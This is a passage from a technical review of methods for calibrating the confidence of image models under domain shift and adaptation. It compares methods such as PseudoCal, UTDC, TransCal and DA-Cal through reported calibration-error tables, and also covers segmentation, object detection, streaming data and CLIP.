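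Suppose the easy set gives a temperature of 1.2 and the hard set gives 4. If mean confidence is 80% on the validation photographs and 56% on the target, $\alpha$ is 0.7 and the combined temperature is 1.52.

Zou and colleagues report these ECE values, in percent, for a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet and not adapted:

| Test images | No correction | Source temperature | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, hardest version | 9.5 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
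| ImageNet-V2, mildest version | 4.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions) | 17.9 | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.6 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| Images selected to fool a ResNet-50 | 50.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

ACE barely affected calibration on ordinary ImageNet photographs, an advantage over the noise method. With the spline calibrator, it lowered ECE on ImageNet-Sketch much further, from 19.6% to 6.9%. But it did less well on images selected to fool a ResNet-50, where confidence stays high on mistakes. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that confidence may be a poor measure of some shifts and that their formula gives values of $\alpha$ further from the best one on very difficult datasets.

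This is worrying for adapted models. If alignment makes mean confidence equal in both domains, $\alpha$ is 1 and ACE returns the source temperature. If adaptation raised target confidence in the example to 84%, $\alpha$ would be 1.05 and the temperature would fall to 1.16, although the right temperature might be much higher.

The hard set is also limited because it contains the same mistakes as the easy set, with fewer correct predictions. If the model is more confident in its mistakes on clip art than in its mistakes on photographs, changing the proportion of mistakes won't reproduce that difference. In PseudoCal, Hu and colleagues also distinguish correct from wrong predictions, but they create the mistakes from target images.

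### A temperature for each image

All the temperatures so far apply to a whole target domain, which may contain both familiar and unfamiliar images. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, give each image its own temperature. Their density-aware calibration (DAC) compares an image with the training images in several layers of the network. In layer $l$, let $s_l(x)$ be the distance from the image's features to their $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training images. The distance is large where there are few training images nearby. The temperature is

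$$S(x)=w_0+\sum_l w_l\,s_l(x),\qquad w_l\ge0.$$

DAC chooses the weights by minimising the Brier score on source validation images. The weights on the distances can't be negative, so a greater distance never lowers the temperature. As with a single temperature, the predicted class stays the same. A second calibrator can then correct the remaining miscalibration.

With a single layer, $w_0=0.5$ and $w_1=2$, an image at distance 0.25 gets a temperature of 1, while one at distance 0.75 gets a temperature of 2. If both images have logits of 4, 2 and 1, their confidences are 0.84 and 0.63. Ordinary temperature scaling would give them the same confidence.

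Fitting DAC requires labelled source validation images and the features of the training images, but no target data. DAC assumes that a model makes more mistakes on images far from its training data. This is often reasonable, but the plain-background Caltech photographs in the accuracy-estimation experiments were unusual and still easy to classify. The formula may also have to extrapolate to the distances typical of clip art, because most source validation images are close to the training images and provide little information about how quickly the temperature should rise at those distances.

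Tomani and colleagues tested models trained only on source data, averaging ECE over clean images and five severities of corruption. Adding DAC to temperature scaling lowered the average over twelve networks from 7.3% to 6.1%, and every network improved at least slightly. The gain was largest for VGG16 on CIFAR-100, where ECE fell from 11.5% to 6.5%. Across temperature scaling and four other calibrators, adding DAC lowered ECE in 59 of the 60 combinations of network and calibrator. The exception was a neural-network calibrator for a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, where ECE rose from 11.0% to 15.0%.

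The gains were less consistent on real shifts. Roschewitz and colleagues found that DAC helped substantially on mammograms from different scanners, made some calibrators worse on tissue images with different stains, and had little effect on several other datasets. Corruptions that gradually degrade an image may also gradually increase its distance from the training data, but a new stain or drawing style does not necessarily do so.

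Adaptation could weaken the distance signal too. After alignment, a misclassified clip-art image might lie close to photographs of the wrong class. The difference could still show in earlier layers, which is a good reason to include them, but the DAC experiments did not include adapted models.

### Do image-specific temperatures explain the gains?

Kim and Kwon's energy-based calibrator, from 2024, also gives each image its own temperature, but it needs only the logits. It calculates the temperature from the energy,

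$$F(z)=-\ln\sum_k e^{z_k},$$

which becomes more negative as the logits grow, even if the softmax probabilities stay the same. To fit the calibrator, the developer combines source validation images with a small set of images unrelated to the task.

Roschewitz and colleagues suspected that the unrelated images might account for much of the benefit, so they gave the same images, photographs of textures, to ordinary temperature scaling and other calibrators. On eight tasks with real shifts, temperature scaling with textures worked at least as well as the energy-based method. Once all the calibrators had access to the textures, they did not differ significantly.

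A texture belongs to none of the task's classes, so any confident class prediction on it is unjustified. Textures therefore probably raise the fitted temperature, much as extra mistakes would. They helped even on medical images, which they don't resemble, so they may work by lowering confidence in general rather than by imitating the shift.

The number of textures determines how cautious the calibrator becomes. Roschewitz and colleagues used about one texture for every ten validation images, which balanced calibration on familiar and shifted data well on most datasets. The textures worsened the calibration of three-network ensembles under several shifts. For ensembles, calibrating each network on ordinary validation images before averaging worked better.

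These results come from networks that were not adapted to the target. Adding textures to the validation set of an adapted model would be an easy experiment, but no fixed proportion of textures can be right for every amount of overconfidence that adaptation produces.

### Learning from several labelled domains

A developer with labelled images from several real domains wouldn't need to invent the shifts. Pooling the images is the simplest option, but it can hide calibration errors in individual domains. Suppose a model is 60% confident on every image and has an accuracy of 80% in one domain and 40% in another of the same size. Its ECE is 20% in each domain but zero on the pooled images.

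*Robust calibration with multidomain temperature scaling* (2022) examines this difference with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, treating each type and severity of corruption as its own domain. The method learns a regression that predicts a domain's temperature from its features. For example, if photographs needed a temperature of 1.5, paintings 2.0 and sketches 2.8, the regression might predict 2.4 for clip art whose features fell halfway between those of paintings and sketches.

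Gong and colleagues also calibrate with labelled sets from several domains. A new domain is then more likely to resemble one of them or lie between them.

Both approaches assume that the relation between images and temperature carries over to the new domain. With many domains, the developer can test this by leaving one out and predicting its temperature. Office-Home has only three domains besides the target, which gives a regression very little data. Its labelled domains may also all be easier than the target. Roschewitz and colleagues consider it highly impractical to require several domains that reliably capture the shifts that will occur in use.

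Adaptation adds another difficulty, because the model may have trained on labels in the source domains but only on its own predictions in the target. The source and target temperatures would then differ partly because of this difference in training, and a regression on image features may not capture that. A developer who has only photographs could use corrupted copies of them as the extra domains, but the regression would then learn how temperature varies between kinds of corruption, not between photographs and clip art.

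## How do the methods compare when tested side by side?

The fairest comparisons apply several calibrators to the same adapted models. Two studies, one by Hu and colleagues and one by Penso and Goldberger, did this on four benchmarks each, and both included the source temperature, CPCS and TransCal. The table shows their errors as percentages. Hu and colleagues report ECE averaged over six adaptation methods, while Penso and Goldberger report adaptive ECE for one method. Values are comparable only within a row.

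| Experiment | No correction | Source temperature | CPCS | TransCal | Ensemble | The paper's own method | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, Office-Home | 17.1 | 9.5 | 17.1 | 10.3 | 13.2 | PseudoCal: 5.2 | 2.2 |
| Hu and colleagues, Office-31 | 11.3 | 10.3 | 15.4 | 7.0 | 8.2 | PseudoCal: 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Hu and colleagues, VisDA | 16.2 | 12.7 | 13.8 | 7.2 | 14.0 | PseudoCal: 4.5 | 1.1 |
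| Hu and colleagues, DomainNet | 12.6 | 9.2 | 8.8 | 17.7 | 10.0 | PseudoCal: 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Penso and Goldberger, Office-Home, CDAN+E | 31.3 | 16.7 | 24.4 | 22.1 | – | UTDC: 7.9 | 5.2 |
| Penso and Goldberger, Office-31, CDAN+E | 13.9 | 12.8 | 14.5 | 14.0 | – | UTDC: 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Penso and Goldberger, VisDA, CDAN+E | 29.9 | 23.4 | 26.9 | 36.7 | – | UTDC: 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Penso and Goldberger, DomainNet, DANN+E | 18.8 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 24.0 | – | UTDC: 8.2 | 1.2 |

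(CDAN+E flatters UTDC on VisDA. With DANN+E and DANN, it leaves 6.6% and 13.1%.)

PseudoCal and UTDC have the lowest error of the usable methods in every row, usually by a wide margin. But each of these results comes from a paper that proposes the winning method, so independent reruns could narrow the gap. CPCS and TransCal were designed to improve on the source temperature, yet each has higher error than it in six of the eight rows. CPCS beats it only on DomainNet, by about half a point in both papers.

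### Exceptions to the ranking

PseudoCal has the lowest error in 21 of the 24 combinations of adaptation method and benchmark that Hu and colleagues report. TransCal has the lowest error in the other three: BNM on DomainNet (5.9% against 7.1%), MCD on VisDA (3.7% against 6.7%) and SAFN on Office-31 (4.7% against 5.9%).

The source temperature compares better with PseudoCal on individual tasks. On Office-Home, it beats PseudoCal in 19 of the 72 combinations of task and adaptation method, and in 18 of those 19 the target is product pictures or real-world photographs. The models are most accurate on these two targets, so a temperature fitted on source data is less likely to be far off.

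Several methods worsen calibration when the model is already fairly well calibrated. When ATDOC adapts a model from Amazon pictures to DSLR photos, the ECE is 4.6% before correction. PseudoCal raises it by 2 points, CPCS raises it to 8.0% and TransCal to 14.2%, while the source temperature lowers it to 3.4%. In the opposite direction, from DSLR photos to Amazon pictures, the source temperature raises the ECE with MCD from 16.4% to 32.1%. For all six adaptation methods, a temperature fitted on webcam or DSLR photos makes calibration on Amazon pictures worse on average. The webcam and DSLR domains contain only 795 and 498 images, and they are easy to classify, so the model probably gets almost all the validation images right, which pushes the fitted temperature down.

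TransCal makes calibration worse on DomainNet, raising the ECE from 8–10% to 20–24% for ATDOC, MCC, CDAN and MCD. For ATDOC adapted from paintings to real images, the ECE after TransCal is 26.7%, although the model's error rate is only 25.1%. Overconfidence alone can't produce an ECE larger than the error rate, so TransCal must have made the model underconfident.

The other results fit this explanation. If each model went from overconfident in every bin to underconfident in every bin, its calibration errors before and after TransCal add up to the fall in its average confidence. That sum is between 27 and 32 points for every adaptation method except BNM. BNM's models started 24 points overconfident, so lowering their confidence by 30 points would leave them about 6 points underconfident, close to the 5.9% error that TransCal achieved. TransCal may have beaten PseudoCal here because BNM's models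 happened to need a very large correction.

### PseudoCal against UTDC

Neither paper tests the other's method, and Penso compares UTDC with the same baselines in his later thesis. We can still compare the methods indirectly by the share of the oracle's error reduction that each achieves. The UTDC figures here are averages over all three adaptation methods that Penso and Goldberger used.

| Benchmark | Error left by PseudoCal (%) | Error left by UTDC (%) | Share removed by PseudoCal | Share removed by UTDC |
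|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 5.2 | 8.7 | 80% | 79% |
| Office-31 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 69% | 77% |
| VisDA | 4.5 | 7.8 | 77% | 80% |
| DomainNet | 2.8 | 7.2 | 86% | 62% |

The two methods look about equally good on the first three benchmarks. PseudoCal leaves a smaller error on Office-Home and VisDA, but its models were much better calibrated to begin with. Its lead on DomainNet is larger, though the two papers use different tasks there. UTDC has a small advantage in this comparison because it chooses its temperature using a version of the measure it is scored on.

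A direct comparison of PseudoCal and UTDC would take little compute, since both work on models that are already trained. It should include models adapted with BNM, because PseudoCal's errors are largest on these models and BNM might also distort UTDC's accuracy estimate.

### Why do the papers disagree?

Wang and colleagues report an average ECE of 26.8% for uncorrected CDAN on Office-Home, while Hu and colleagues report 14.6%. The first figure covers nine tasks and the second covers twelve, but that doesn't explain the gap, because Hu and colleagues' results also average 14.6% on the same nine tasks.

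Accuracy doesn't explain the difference either, since it averages 66.2% over those nine tasks in one paper and 65.3% in the other. Wang and colleagues print an average of 68.3%, which doesn't match their individual results. Both papers use a ResNet-50. The choice of bins is unlikely to matter much, because a model that is overconfident in every bin has the same ECE however many bins there are.

The remaining difference is in the models' confidence. If the models were overconfident in every bin, their average confidence was about 93% in Wang and colleagues' experiments and 80% in Hu and colleagues'. The two training recipes evidently produced models with similar accuracy but very different confidence. Hu and colleagues trained each method with its official code until convergence. The two set-ups could differ in learning rate, number of iterations or weight on the adaptation loss, and neither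 paper includes a test that would separate the effects of these factors.

The entropy weight in CDAN+E could explain part of the difference between the papers if only one of them used it. But in Penso and Goldberger's experiments, which followed Wang and colleagues' set-up, adding it to DANN raised the error by only 6 points, and plain DANN already had an error of 24%. This again suggests that the training recipe matters more than the variant. Uncorrected ECE for CDAN models also varies across other papers, from 10.3% in Pampari and Ermon's to 14.0% in Salvador and colleagues'.

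The choice of recipe also affects which calibrator looks best. Three papers report results for the nine Office-Home tasks that start from art, clip art or product pictures. These are the average ECE values in percent:

| Paper | Adaptation method | No correction | Source temperature | CPCS | TransCal | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | CDAN | 28.8 | 18.7 | 23.5 | 16.9 | 6.6 |
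| Hu and colleagues | CDAN | 14.8 | 8.1 | 18.5 | 11.7 | 2.7 |
| Penso and Goldberger | CDAN+E | 31.3 | 16.8 | 24.5 | 22.1 | 5.4 |

CPCS is worse than the source temperature in all three papers. TransCal is better only in the paper that introduced it.

TransCal can fail even on very overconfident models. Penso and Goldberger's models were as overconfident as those of Wang and colleagues, but TransCal, run with its original code, gave temperatures that were too low. On VisDA, TransCal lowered CDAN's ECE from 15.9% to 4.1% in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but raised the adaptive ECE of CDAN+E from 29.9% to 36.7% in Penso and Goldberger's. TransCal is probably unstable, since it errs in opposite directions in different reruns. This would fit the earlier worry that optimising its objective can produce a small error by changing the weights instead of the temperature.

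### Do proper scores change the ranking?

When two methods differ only in their temperature, any difference in NLL or Brier score comes from the confidence, because accuracy stays the same. Penso and Goldberger report both scores for CDAN+E on Office-Home. Hu and colleagues report them for one task, in which MCC adapts a Vision Transformer from clip art to sketches.

| Method | Office-Home: ECE (%) | NLL | Brier | Clip art to sketches: ECE (%) | NLL | Brier |
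|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.3 | 3.40 | 0.74 | 11.5 | 1.959 | 0.567 |
| Source temperature | 16.8 | 2.18 | 0.65 | 10.6 | 1.942 | 0.565 |
| CPCS | 24.5 | 3.48 | 0.71 | 5.5 | 1.878 | 0.558 |
| TransCal | 22.1 | 2.70 | 0.69 | 23.4 | 2.109 | 0.628 |
| Ensemble | – | – | – | 10.1 | 1.926 | 0.562 |
| PseudoCal | – | – | – | 3.6 | 1.870 | 0.555 |
| UTDC | 8.0 | 1.95 | 0.62 | – | – | – |
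| Oracle | 5.4 | 1.92 | 0.61 | 1.3 | 1.860 | 0.552 |

On the sketch task, all three measures rank the methods in the same order. On Office-Home, the rankings differ only in that CPCS is better than no correction by ECE and Brier score but slightly worse by NLL. This is probably because CPCS made the model even more confident on the two tasks with clip art as the target, and NLL penalises confident mistakes heavily.

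Some of the differences between methods also look smaller under proper scores. On the sketch task, PseudoCal's ECE is a third lower than CPCS's, but its NLL is only 0.008 lower, so choosing PseudoCal over CPCS here would bring little gain.

TransCal's original results also show an improvement in NLL. For MDD on six Office-Home tasks, Wang and colleagues report an average NLL of 2.57 without correction, 2.00 with the source temperature, 1.66 with TransCal and 1.56 with the oracle. TransCal minimises a form of ECE, not NLL, so the lower NLL is good evidence that it improved those models. Differences in how calibration is measured therefore don't fully explain the disagreement with later papers.

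### What an ensemble costs and gains

An ensemble of adapted networks needs no target labels or source data for calibration. In Hu and colleagues' closed-set tests, it lowered ECE on all 144 combinations of task and adaptation method. No other method did so, and even PseudoCal raised ECE on three combinations.

The improvements were small, however. The ensemble removed about a quarter as much error as the oracle on Office-Home and DomainNet, about a third as much on Office-31, and only 14% as much on VisDA. Averaging lowers confidence where the networks disagree. If one network is 95% confident in "chair" and another is 95% confident in "lamp", neither class averages much more than 50%, but if both are wrongly 95% confident in "chair", the average stays at 95%. Networks adapted with the same loss to the same images may well share many of their mistakes, and adding more networks would not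 reveal these.

An ensemble of five also takes about five times as much compute to train and run, whereas PseudoCal needs one extra pass through the target images. The ensemble may make up for some of this by improving accuracy, which temperature scaling cannot do.

Combining ensembling with post-hoc calibration might work better than either alone. Roschewitz and colleagues rank ensembles among the most effective ways to improve calibration under shift, at least for models that have not been adapted. They got better results by calibrating each network before averaging, so the natural test for adapted models is to apply PseudoCal or UTDC to each network and then average the predictions. The ensemble could be underconfident, because averaging usually lowers confidence and can also raise accuracy. Roschewitz and colleagues also cite conflicting evidence on whether ensembles are better calibrated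 than their members.

### How good is the yardstick?

On small test sets, noise alone can produce a noticeable ECE. Splitting the DSLR domain's 498 images into 15 bins with equal numbers of images leaves about 33 per bin. If a perfectly calibrated model had 90% accuracy in every bin, its adaptive ECE would average about 4%. With VisDA's 55,000 real images, the same model would average about 0.4%. Fixed-width bins reduce this noise when most images fall in the top bin, but they don't eliminate it.

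The oracle's results are consistent with this. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, it leaves a calibration error of 2.4% to 3.6% on DSLR photos and 0.5% to 1.8% on VisDA. Two of the three cases in which PseudoCal worsened calibration are on DSLR photos, and in both the error rose by about 2 points. Comparing two temperatures on the same images cancels some of the noise, but a difference of this size on one small task is weak evidence.

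Nearly all these comparisons also measure only the confidence in the predicted class. Suppose a model is 80% confident on every image and predicts "chair" and "lamp" equally often. If 60% of its chair predictions and all of its lamp predictions are right, its ECE is zero, although its confidence is 20 points too high for chairs and 20 points too low for lamps. ECE also doesn't measure how the model divides the remaining probability, which matters to a doctor who wants to know the second most likely diagnosis.

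A NeurIPS reviewer of the TransCal paper by Wang and colleagues objected that this measure merges all the classes and so favours methods with a single temperature. The reviewer added that vector and matrix scaling can outperform temperature scaling if they are regularised to prevent overfitting. Penso and Goldberger fitted both on source data and, with CDAN+E on Office-Home, found an adaptive ECE of 18.9% for vector scaling and 36.0% for matrix scaling, compared with 16.7% for the source temperature. Overfitting may partly explain these poor results.

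The oracle has the same limitation, since it also uses one temperature for all images. A method that performs almost as well as the oracle has found nearly the best single temperature, but individual classes or groups of images may still be badly calibrated.

Target labels may also have influenced some design choices. Hu and colleagues support PseudoCal's mixing ratio with results on Office-Home, which is also one of their test benchmarks. UTDC's main results use the accuracy estimator that was most accurate on three of the four benchmarks. Neither choice is likely to explain the large gains, because PseudoCal also works with nearby ratios and UTDC with the other estimators. But the margin over other methods could be somewhat smaller on a new target. The adaptation methods may have a similar problem, because researchers have tuned them on these benchmarks for years, so models in real use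 could be less accurate and therefore harder to calibrate.

The benchmarks date from 2010 to 2019, and almost all the networks are ResNets. The transformer result on sketches comes from a single task. Some newer networks are underconfident before any correction, and a method that tends to set the temperature too high would make them even less confident. In their broader study, Roschewitz and colleagues found that recent methods designed for shifts did not necessarily improve much on simpler ones, but they did not test CPCS, TransCal, PseudoCal or UTDC. A similar study of adapted models, run by people who had proposed none of the methods, would be a much better basis for choosing between them.

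## Do the methods carry over to segmentation, streaming data and vision-language models?

The calibration methods compared so far rely on a classifier that gives each image one label and stays fixed during calibration, and on a labelled source domain. A car's camera system, however, has to label every pixel or draw boxes around objects, and it may keep adapting as the weather changes. A vision-language model such as CLIP can classify images without a labelled source domain for the task.

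### One temperature for every pixel

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, and some parts of a scene are much harder to classify than others. This is a problem for the obvious calibration method, which treats each pixel as a separate image and fits one temperature for all of them.

Suppose a model labels 90% of the pixels in a street scene as road, with 98% accuracy, and the other 10% as pedestrian, with 60% accuracy. If it is equally confident about every pixel, a single temperature can set its confidence to the overall accuracy of 94.2%. The ECE over all pixels is then zero, but the model is 34 points overconfident about pedestrians. With a margin of 4 everywhere, as in the earlier two-class examples, matching confidence to accuracy would require a temperature of 1.03 for road pixels and 9.9 for pedestrian pixels. Real networks are usually less confident on hard pixels,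 so the problem is milder in practice.

Hu and colleagues tested PseudoCal in this pixel-by-pixel way on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. They trained the models on synthetic street scenes from GTA5 or SYNTHIA and did not adapt them, so the results show how well PseudoCal handles the shift but not the effects of adaptation. These are the ECE values in percent:

| Calibrator | Trained on GTA5 | Trained on SYNTHIA | Average |
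|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.87 | 23.08 | 15.48 |
| Source temperature | 4.61 | 19.24 | 11.93 |
| Ensemble | 2.66 | 20.84 | 11.75 |
| PseudoCal | 5.73 | 15.99 | 10.86 |
| Oracle temperature | 0.52 | 4.50 | 2.51 |

PseudoCal had the best average of the usable methods only because of its result on SYNTHIA. For the model trained on GTA5, both the ensemble and the source temperature did better. On average, PseudoCal removed 36% as much error as the oracle did, compared with about 80% on Office-Home.

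The layout of street scenes may be part of the reason. PseudoCal needs to blend content from different classes, but most street photographs have road at the bottom and sky at the top, so pixels at the same position in two photographs often belong to the same class. Keeping those pairs would add many easy cases and lower the temperature, while discarding them would leave too little road and sky in the calibration set.

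One temperature may not be enough, even though the oracle's error is low. The road example shows that pooled ECE can be close to zero while a small but important class remains badly calibrated.

### DA-Cal: learning temperatures during adaptation

Li and colleagues propose DA-Cal, which gives each pixel its own temperature. It builds on their finding that accuracy dropped when soft pseudo-labels replaced hard ones.

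They argue that if soft labels were the true class probabilities, training on them would give the same average loss as training on labels sampled from those probabilities. Since accuracy falls, they infer that the soft labels are poorly calibrated and that better temperatures should make them more useful.

This argument has a gap because hard pseudo-labels always name the most likely class instead of being drawn at random from the class probabilities. If a pixel has a 60% chance of being road, an accurate soft label trains the network towards 60% confidence, while a hard label trains it towards 100%. These targets differ even when the model is perfectly calibrated. Calibration also doesn't guarantee the right probabilities for each pixel. The earlier model that assigned 1/65 to every class was calibrated, but a network could learn nothing from its soft labels. Soft labels might therefore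 reduce accuracy simply because they provide a weaker training signal.

The experiments are more persuasive than the argument. They use DAFormer, a self-training method, to adapt from GTA5 to Cityscapes, and measure accuracy by mean intersection over union (mIoU). This is the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the classes.

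| Pseudo-labels used in training | mIoU (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 68.3 | 12.6 |
| Soft | 61.3 | 8.6 |
| Hard and soft | 68.6 | 10.5 |
| Soft, with learned temperatures | 67.5 | 6.8 |
| Hard and soft, with learned temperatures | 69.4 | 5.8 |

Plain soft labels gave a less accurate but better calibrated network than hard labels did, which fits the earlier point that hard labels push confidence up. Learned temperatures recovered most of the lost accuracy, so calibration probably affects how useful soft labels are. But soft labels alone still did slightly worse than hard ones, and Li and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to how the two kinds of label behave during training.

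DA-Cal learns the temperatures while the segmentation network adapts. Each training step works as follows:

1. A small temperature network takes an image and its logits as input and outputs a temperature for every pixel.
2. Dividing the logits by these temperatures gives calibrated soft labels for source and target images.
3. A temporary copy of the segmentation network takes one training step on the soft labels.
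4. DA-Cal computes the copy's loss on mixed images, made by pasting parts of labelled source images onto target images. The source parts have true labels and the target parts have hard pseudo-labels.
5. It adjusts the temperature network in the direction that would have made this loss lower.
6. It trains the actual segmentation network on the source labels, the hard pseudo-labels and the newly calibrated soft labels.

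The mixed images in the last step contain different source classes from those in step 4, which is meant to prevent overfitting. Using the same classes in both steps raised ECE from 5.8% to 6.4%.

The method favours temperatures that make the soft labels more useful for training. This is not quite the same as reducing calibration error, which none of these steps measures. The method treats every pseudo-label on the target parts of the mixed images as correct, so only the source labels provide reliable information about mistakes. Both domains share the same temperature network, so a target pixel probably gets a high temperature when it resembles source pixels on which the model is unreliable.

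DA-Cal therefore still assumes that something carries over from the source, but this assumption is weaker than that of a shared temperature. Image appearance seems to matter, since a version that used only the logits had an ECE of 7.9%. The learned temperatures also look sensible. After adaptation from synthetic to real street scenes, they are higher at object edges and on surfaces such as roads and building fronts, whose synthetic textures differ from real ones. After adaptation from clear to bad weather, they are low on roads but higher for distant or partly hidden objects.

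### How much of the gain is post-hoc?

Li and colleagues offer two versions of DA-Cal. DA-Cal-PH (post-hoc) keeps the temperature network and applies it to the outputs of the finished model. DA-Cal-BI builds the temperatures into the training loss, so the finished model needs no correction. DA-Cal-BI performs close to the post-hoc version, with an mIoU of 69.1% and an ECE of 6.0%.

Only the last step of DA-Cal-PH is post-hoc in the usual sense. In both versions, the developer trains the temperatures together with the segmentation network, so neither can simply be applied to a model that has already been adapted. Applying the trained temperatures leaves every pixel's predicted class unchanged, but the joint training changes the predictions.

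The next table compares DA-Cal with other methods on models adapted with DAFormer for street scenes and with CAFA for electron-microscope images. ACDC contains street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The last column shows a separate model trained on target labels, not an oracle temperature, so DA-Cal can have a lower error. All values are ECE in percent.

| Shift | No correction | Source temperature | Ensemble | PseudoCal | DA-Cal | Trained on target labels |
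|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 to Cityscapes | 12.6 | 10.3 | 9.1 | 8.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| SYNTHIA to Cityscapes | 18.7 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| Cityscapes to ACDC | 22.8 | 20.2 | 17.7 | 17.6 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| Fruit-fly to mouse tissue | 21.7 | 17.4 | 8.7 | 10.9 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Rat to human tissue | 14.0 | 11.0 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 5.1 |

These values aren't comparable with those of Hu and colleagues. For street scenes, Li and colleagues compute ECE for each class and then average over the classes, while for tissue they count only the foreground. Averaging over classes exposes errors on rare classes that a pooled score can hide. In the road example, it would give an ECE of 19% instead of zero.

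DA-Cal has the lowest ECE of the usable methods on all five tasks, and PseudoCal has a lower ECE than the source temperature on all of them. Having a temperature for each pixel isn't the main source of DA-Cal's advantage. When Li and colleagues fitted pixel-level temperatures with the source method and with PseudoCal on the street scenes, ECE fell by only 0.3 to 1.5 points. With DAFormer, DA-Cal's ECE was another 1.8 to 4.6 points lower than that of pixel-level PseudoCal.

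Some of that extra gain may come from training on soft labels, which alone lowered ECE from 12.6% to 10.5%. Applying PseudoCal to a network trained on both hard and soft labels would separate the benefit of soft labels from that of learned temperatures. DA-Cal increased DAFormer's training time from 16.2 to 22.5 hours, while PseudoCal doesn't require further training of the segmentation network.

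An earlier method, *Cal-SFDA* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), brought calibration into source-free segmentation with a differentiable form of ECE. Ordinary ECE is hard to optimise by gradient descent because it changes abruptly when a prediction moves between bins. The code (Jo-wang, GitHub) first trains a source-only model and then trains a second network, the value net, from a selected checkpoint. So Cal-SFDA already made calibration part of training, as DA-Cal does. The main difference in data is that DA-Cal uses labelled source images throughout adaptation.

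### Object detection

A detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Calibration should mean that 80% of boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct, but whether a box counts as correct depends on how closely it has to match the object. Suppose 80 of 100 such boxes overlap their objects by at least half, and 55 overlap by at least three quarters. The detector is calibrated under the looser rule and overconfident by 25 percentage points under the stricter one.

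A detector gives no score to objects it misses, so it can miss 30 of 100 pedestrians and still be well calibrated on the boxes it draws. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* points out that later stages of a detector can't recover objects for which the earlier stages proposed no box. Post-hoc calibration can't recover them either, because it only changes the scores of existing boxes.

The survey lists more than 50 cross-domain detection methods in a table and describes only one as explicitly addressing calibration error. It finds that papers rarely report calibration and that no standard method optimises accuracy and calibration together during adaptation. Researchers also have not agreed on whether to report calibration by class, by domain or in some other way.

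The usual accuracy measure, mean average precision, can't fill this gap because it depends only on how the scores rank the boxes. Squaring every score would turn 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.5 into 0.25 but leave the ranking, and so the mean average precision, unchanged. A method can therefore lead the benchmarks even if its scores are useless as probabilities.

Poorly calibrated confidence also causes problems during adaptation, because it lets wrong pseudo-labels into training. According to the survey, miscalibration can vary with class, object size and position in the image, so a single correction is less likely to work.

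Of the classification methods, matching mean confidence to estimated accuracy seems the easiest to transfer to object detection, provided the developer can estimate the share of correct boxes. PseudoCal would need more changes because it blends pairs of images. Blending two street scenes adds real cars that the main image's labels don't include, so correct detections could count as mistakes.

### Streaming data

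In test-time adaptation, the model changes while it is in use, so its best temperature may change too. Suppose a two-class model has a margin of 2 on every image and an accuracy of 70%. The best temperature is 2.36. If entropy minimisation doubles the margins to 4 without correcting any mistakes, the best temperature becomes 4.72. The old temperature would then give a confidence of 84%, which is 14 points too high.

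Calibration can change this much in practice, since the error tripled in Nam and colleagues' run with Tent. The direction of the error also differed between the two networks in *MIRA*, so a developer can't just raise the temperature by a fixed amount after each batch.

Refitting can keep up with the changes if there are enough images. In the ATDOC run described earlier, Hu and colleagues refitted PseudoCal at each checkpoint. The corrected ECE was 4.4% at iteration 100 and 2.9% at iteration 500, even though the uncorrected error rose over the same period. But this was ordinary domain adaptation with a full target dataset, not a stream.

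A single batch contains too little information to fit a temperature reliably. With 36 images and 70% accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy is 7.6 points. If the margin is 4, an error of that size would move the fitted temperature from 4.7 to 3.2 or 7.9, even with true labels. PseudoCal could form many blends from 36 images, but they would not be independent because they would reuse the same images. If the batch came from a few seconds of video, the model might assign every image to the same class, and PseudoCal would have no pairs to blend.

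Storing recent images would reduce the noise. With 720 images, the standard error would fall to 1.7 points and the fitted temperature would usually lie between 4.3 and 5.2. Storing the images takes memory, and the developer would also need computing time to rerun the current model on them, because their old logits would come from earlier versions. The stored images also become misleading if the domain changes. Daytime images, for example, are a poor basis for calibrating the model in a car that has just entered a tunnel.

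It may be more practical to choose an adaptation objective that doesn't inflate confidence, such as the energy-based one in *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation*. A useful comparison would run this objective and Tent on the same changing stream, with Tent's temperature refitted from a buffer. It would report ECE over time instead of one average for the whole run. There is even less work to build on for object detection, where *Generalization Under Scrutiny* describes test-time adaptation as barely explored.

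### Vision-language models

Because CLIP works from text descriptions, a developer can apply it to new classes without collecting labelled images of them. The task may therefore have no source validation set, which the source temperature, importance weighting and UTDC all need. A temperature fitted on another labelled dataset would help only if CLIP were overconfident to the same degree on both sets of classes.

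Temperature scaling still leaves CLIP's predicted classes unchanged, and the model before adaptation can serve as a reference. Jiang and colleagues found that test-time adaptation raised ECE even on images whose predicted class stayed the same. For those images, a developer could report CLIP's original confidence instead of the adapted one, without needing labels. Because the predictions are the same, the ECE on those images would return to its original value.

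The remaining images are harder to correct because the original confidence refers to a different class. On ImageNet-A, they made up 17% of the images with TPT and 39% with DPE. One option is to choose the temperature that restores the original mean confidence on the unchanged images and apply it to all images. This works only if CLIP was originally roughly calibrated. If its mean confidence on the unchanged images was 60% and its accuracy 50%, the corrected model would still be 10 points overconfident on them. The reference model in *Calibration without Ground Truth* must also be roughly calibrated.

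PseudoCal needs no source data, so in principle it could also calibrate an adapted CLIP model. But TPT tunes the prompt separately for each test image, so there is no single adapted model to run on the blends. The developer would have to tune a prompt for every blend as well, which would roughly double the computation if there were one blend per image. The blending ratio of 0.65 also might not suit CLIP.

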